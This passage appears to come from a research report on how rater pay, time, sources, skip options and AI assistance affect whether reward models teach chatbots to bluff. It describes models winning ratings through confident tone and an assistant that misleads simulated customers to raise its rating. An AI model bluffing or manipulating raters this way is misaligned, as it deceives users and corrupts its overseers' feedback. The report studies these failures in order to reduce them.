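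Letting raters skip comparisons they can't check could reduce how often they reward bluffing, because raters who are forced to choose may go by tone. Suppose each comparison is between a bluff and an honest answer, and raters can't check 60% of the comparisons. If they pick the bluff in 80% of those and in 10% of the ones they can check, the bluff wins 52% of all comparisons. If they skipped the ones they couldn't check, it would win 10% of the rest.

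*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a rating form that let raters prefer either answer, call a tie, or choose "Both bad / cannot judge". The instructions put correctness first and let raters consider length, fluency and politeness only when the answers were otherwise tied. A developer would learn more from separate buttons for "both bad" and "cannot judge", because a rater who calls both answers bad may have caught two errors, while one who cannot judge has caught none.

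Raters also need to be able to use the option without losing out. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to track how often raters choose it and not to penalise them for it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, offered raters "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. The bonus scheme in *Double or Nothing* instead makes skipping the best-paid choice for raters who are unsure.

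The option doesn't help when a rater believes a bluff. It also leaves gaps in the data. If raters skip most medical comparisons, the reward model has to score medical answers using what it learned from other topics, which may include giving higher scores to confident answers. A developer could pay specialists to judge the skipped comparisons. No published study seems to have compared models trained on labels collected with and without this option.

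### Giving raters access to sources

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that rating conditions affect a reward model. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs, each under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model with each set and tested the models on standard benchmarks.

| What raters could use | Reward model's average score | Gain |
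|---|---:|---:|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The protocol required raters to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and to have an AI model run any code. They could not leave the judgment itself to an AI.

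The gain of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance, since reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain of 3.2 points is too large to explain that way. But the experiment combined search engines, AI assistants and stricter rules, so we can't tell how much the sources contributed. It also tested reward models only on general benchmarks, not whether a chatbot trained with them would bluff less.

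Raters also have to open the sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (a correlation of -0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If a confident tone increases trust, it may also discourage raters from checking.

### Labels that reward abstaining

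A developer can also create questions for which abstaining is the right response. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, published in September, did this for criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria:

1. They took 100 questions written by experts, each with a passage that answers it.
2. For each question, they put together six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the right passage, and the other three left out both that passage and others on the same topic.
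3. Four language models answered each question using only the passages supplied, which produced 2,400 answers.
4. An AI judge recorded whether each answer attempted a reply or abstained. It then checked whether the attempts were supported, correct and complete.
5. The researchers turned these judgments into 1,220 preference labels. When the right passage was missing, an abstention beat any attempt to answer.

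For the questions with missing evidence, the developer has removed the relevant passage, so a rater only needs to check whether the model abstained. Even a hurried lay rater could do that. These labels raise approval of "I don't know", so raters need to catch a smaller share of the wrong answers on other questions.

The labels did little at first. Before training, an open model called Ministral-8B picked the preferred answer in 59.3% of test pairs. After training on the legal labels, it picked it in 61.9%. Franzone and colleagues blame differences in length. Their training method scores an answer $r$ by adding up the log-probabilities of its $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), given the question and passages $x$:

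$$s(x, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Each term is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. If each token contributes -0.5, a 12-token abstention scores -6 and a 100-token answer scores -50, whatever the passages contain. A model can then learn about length instead of evidence. When the researchers rewrote answers to make their lengths more similar, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general, non-legal examples raised it to 84.9%, 25.6 points above the untrained model.

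When the right passage is present, the rule ranks any attempt to answer, even a wrong one, above an abstention. This would reward a model for guessing when it can't find the relevant passage among the ten. Ranking correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last would avoid this.

All the labels came from AI judges, so the study provides no evidence about raters' working conditions. Labels rebuilt from other AI judges' decisions agreed with the original labels 91.7% of the time and contradicted them only 1.2% of the time, but the judges could have made the same mistakes, and no lawyers checked their work. Franzone and colleagues also tested only whether models could choose between two answers, not whether they wrote more honest ones.

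The method works best when a model must answer from documents, because a developer can remove a passage from a prompt more easily than a fact from a model's memory. To label questions that the model answers from memory, the developer would have to find out what it knows.

### When slower grading is worse

Filling in a rubric takes longer than choosing the better of two answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers, using a rubric for some tasks and comparisons for others.

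| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| How often the higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation between the lawyers' combined ranking and the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Single judgments were unreliable with either method, judged against guessing, which would put the better answer ahead half the time. Combining the lawyers' comparisons for a task usually recovered the intended order, but combining their rubric scores rarely did. One reason is that two answers of different quality received the same points on about three quarters of the criteria, so the lawyers spent much of their time recording what the answers had in common.

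Whether more time leads to better labels depends on how raters use it. With three extra minutes, a rater may look up a citation and discover that it is invented, but may find nothing if a form takes up that time.

The result is less clear for honesty because the intended order was based on six features of quality, including depth, precision and "willingness to take positions", rather than on accuracy alone. A model that learned this order might state its positions more firmly whether or not they were right. The rubrics did deduct points for hallucinations, and when GPT-5.4 graded the answers, these deductions offset the extra points earned by the answers that were meant to be better. Those answers tended to be longer, so they may have contained more errors.

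Length also explains some of the advantage of comparisons. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would prefer the better answer only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54%.

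Developers can combine the methods. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal knowledge wrote the rubrics, and rules or an AI model scored the answers. A person then checked each comparison against the rubric. This saves human time, but the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the person agreed with the automatic score. They may have thrown away cases where the person caught an error the AI had missed.

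Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, although many worked for free. They did not train models on the two kinds of label, so it is unknown which would produce the more honest model.

### AI help for raters

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of AI assistance. The researchers trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find faults in ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in the code and describe them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

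CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". When it flagged such an answer, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

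CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone, but more than contractors who worked without it. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics could give raters new shared biases, which training could then pass on to models.

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help mislead people. Their raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers, and an AI fact-checker assessed the same sentences. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. They showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output.

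Showing raters search results and quotations from web pages worked best. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which they could not see, was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), AI explanations also made people rely more on an AI's answers, while retrieved passages made them rely on those answers less, sometimes too little.

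In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Better raters may have been more likely to return, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. But if practice explains much of the improvement, vendors that constantly start and cancel projects are losing accuracy they could keep by retaining raters.

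AI help could also give raters more time for each judgment. Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and sending the other sentences to people who could see the evidence. This system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People had to check only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so a developer could give them nearly seven times as long on each without increasing the total hours. However, nobody checks the verdicts the AI is confident about, so any mistakes among them remain.

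### Rating an answer after its consequences

Some errors become clear only when someone acts on the answer. In the online shop studied by Liang and colleagues, an assistant misled customers much less when its training ratings came after the simulated customer learned whether the product was suitable. The researchers explain the difference by comparing what the two ratings measure. In simplified form:

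$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

$U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer if the facts are $s$. A customer who gives a rating before the outcome relies on their beliefs $b$, which depend on the conversation $z$, so the assistant can improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. The later rating uses outcomes from $P$, a simulation of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant can improve that rating only by helping the customer make a better decision.

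The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant can't influence its mistakes. But it can't expose an invented citation to a nap study if it has no information about whether the study exists. A person or a search tool would have to look for the study and show raters the result before they chose. One careful search could serve every rater who saw that answer, which might cost less than paying each of them to do the same search.

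Real consequences can take longer to appear. A rater can learn within minutes whether a booking succeeded, but may wait years to learn whether a tax adviser's recommendation was sound. So far, the evidence that this method makes models more honest comes from assistants trained on a language model's ratings.

### The missing experiment

*Skywork-Reward-V2* varied what raters could use but stopped at the reward model. McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal test would compare models trained with and without AI help for raters, but that this was too expensive. A test of working conditions would need the same design:

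1. Researchers choose prompts with known answers, including some that nobody can answer, such as a question about an invented study. They prepare one pair of answers for each prompt, and many of the pairs set a convincing bluff against an honest "I don't know".
2. They recruit experts and lay raters, and have both groups judge the same pairs. Nobody can turn a random person into an expert, but researchers can randomly assign pay and time limits within each group.
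3. All raters get the same instructions and the same access to sources.
4. The researchers train one reward model and one chatbot on each set of labels, starting from the same model and using the same settings. They repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run.
5. They ask the chatbots new questions with known answers, and count correct answers, confident errors, hedged errors and abstentions.

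The researchers should count abstentions, because a chatbot could avoid bluffing by refusing to answer anything. They should also train a chatbot on labels taken from the answer key, to show the most that better rating could achieve.

With two levels each of pay, time and expertise, the experiment needs eight sets of labels. Suppose each set covers 2,000 pairs, raters get either 5 or 15 minutes per pair, lay raters earn $15 or $30 an hour, and experts earn $100 or $200. If raters use all their time, their pay comes to about $230,000, most of it for the experts. That is less than half the price Lambert gives for a small commercial contract. A first version could use only lay raters at $15 an hour and vary only the time limit, which would cost about $10,000 in pay. Training the models would cost extra, and 2,000 pairs might be too few to detect a small effect.

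The test of the chatbots also needs to be large. Researchers would need about 1,250 questions per chatbot to detect a fall in bluffing from 30% to 25% with reasonable reliability, before allowing for differences between training runs.

By checking the labels and the reward models as well as the chatbots, researchers could also see at which step an effect disappears.

### What developers would need to disclose

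Outsiders can't tell whether such results apply to a commercial model unless they know how its developer collected ratings. For each major set of human labels, a developer would need to publish:

- what raters earned per hour, counting unpaid training and waiting
- the time limit and how long raters actually took
- where raters lived and how the vendor tested their expertise
- which sources and AI tools they could use
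- how the instructions told them to treat "I don't know"
- whether they could decline to judge, how often they did, and whether it cost them money
- what share of planted errors they caught

The developer would also need to say how much weight these labels had in training, compared with AI judges, automatic checks and users' votes.

Releasing some of the labels themselves would let researchers look for problems the developer missed. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions, reworded prompts or timing records that their tests require. A useful release would include a code number for each rater, the time of each judgment and the order in which the answers appeared. It would also include the comparisons that raters skipped, since those may show where the developer asked for judgments its raters could not make.
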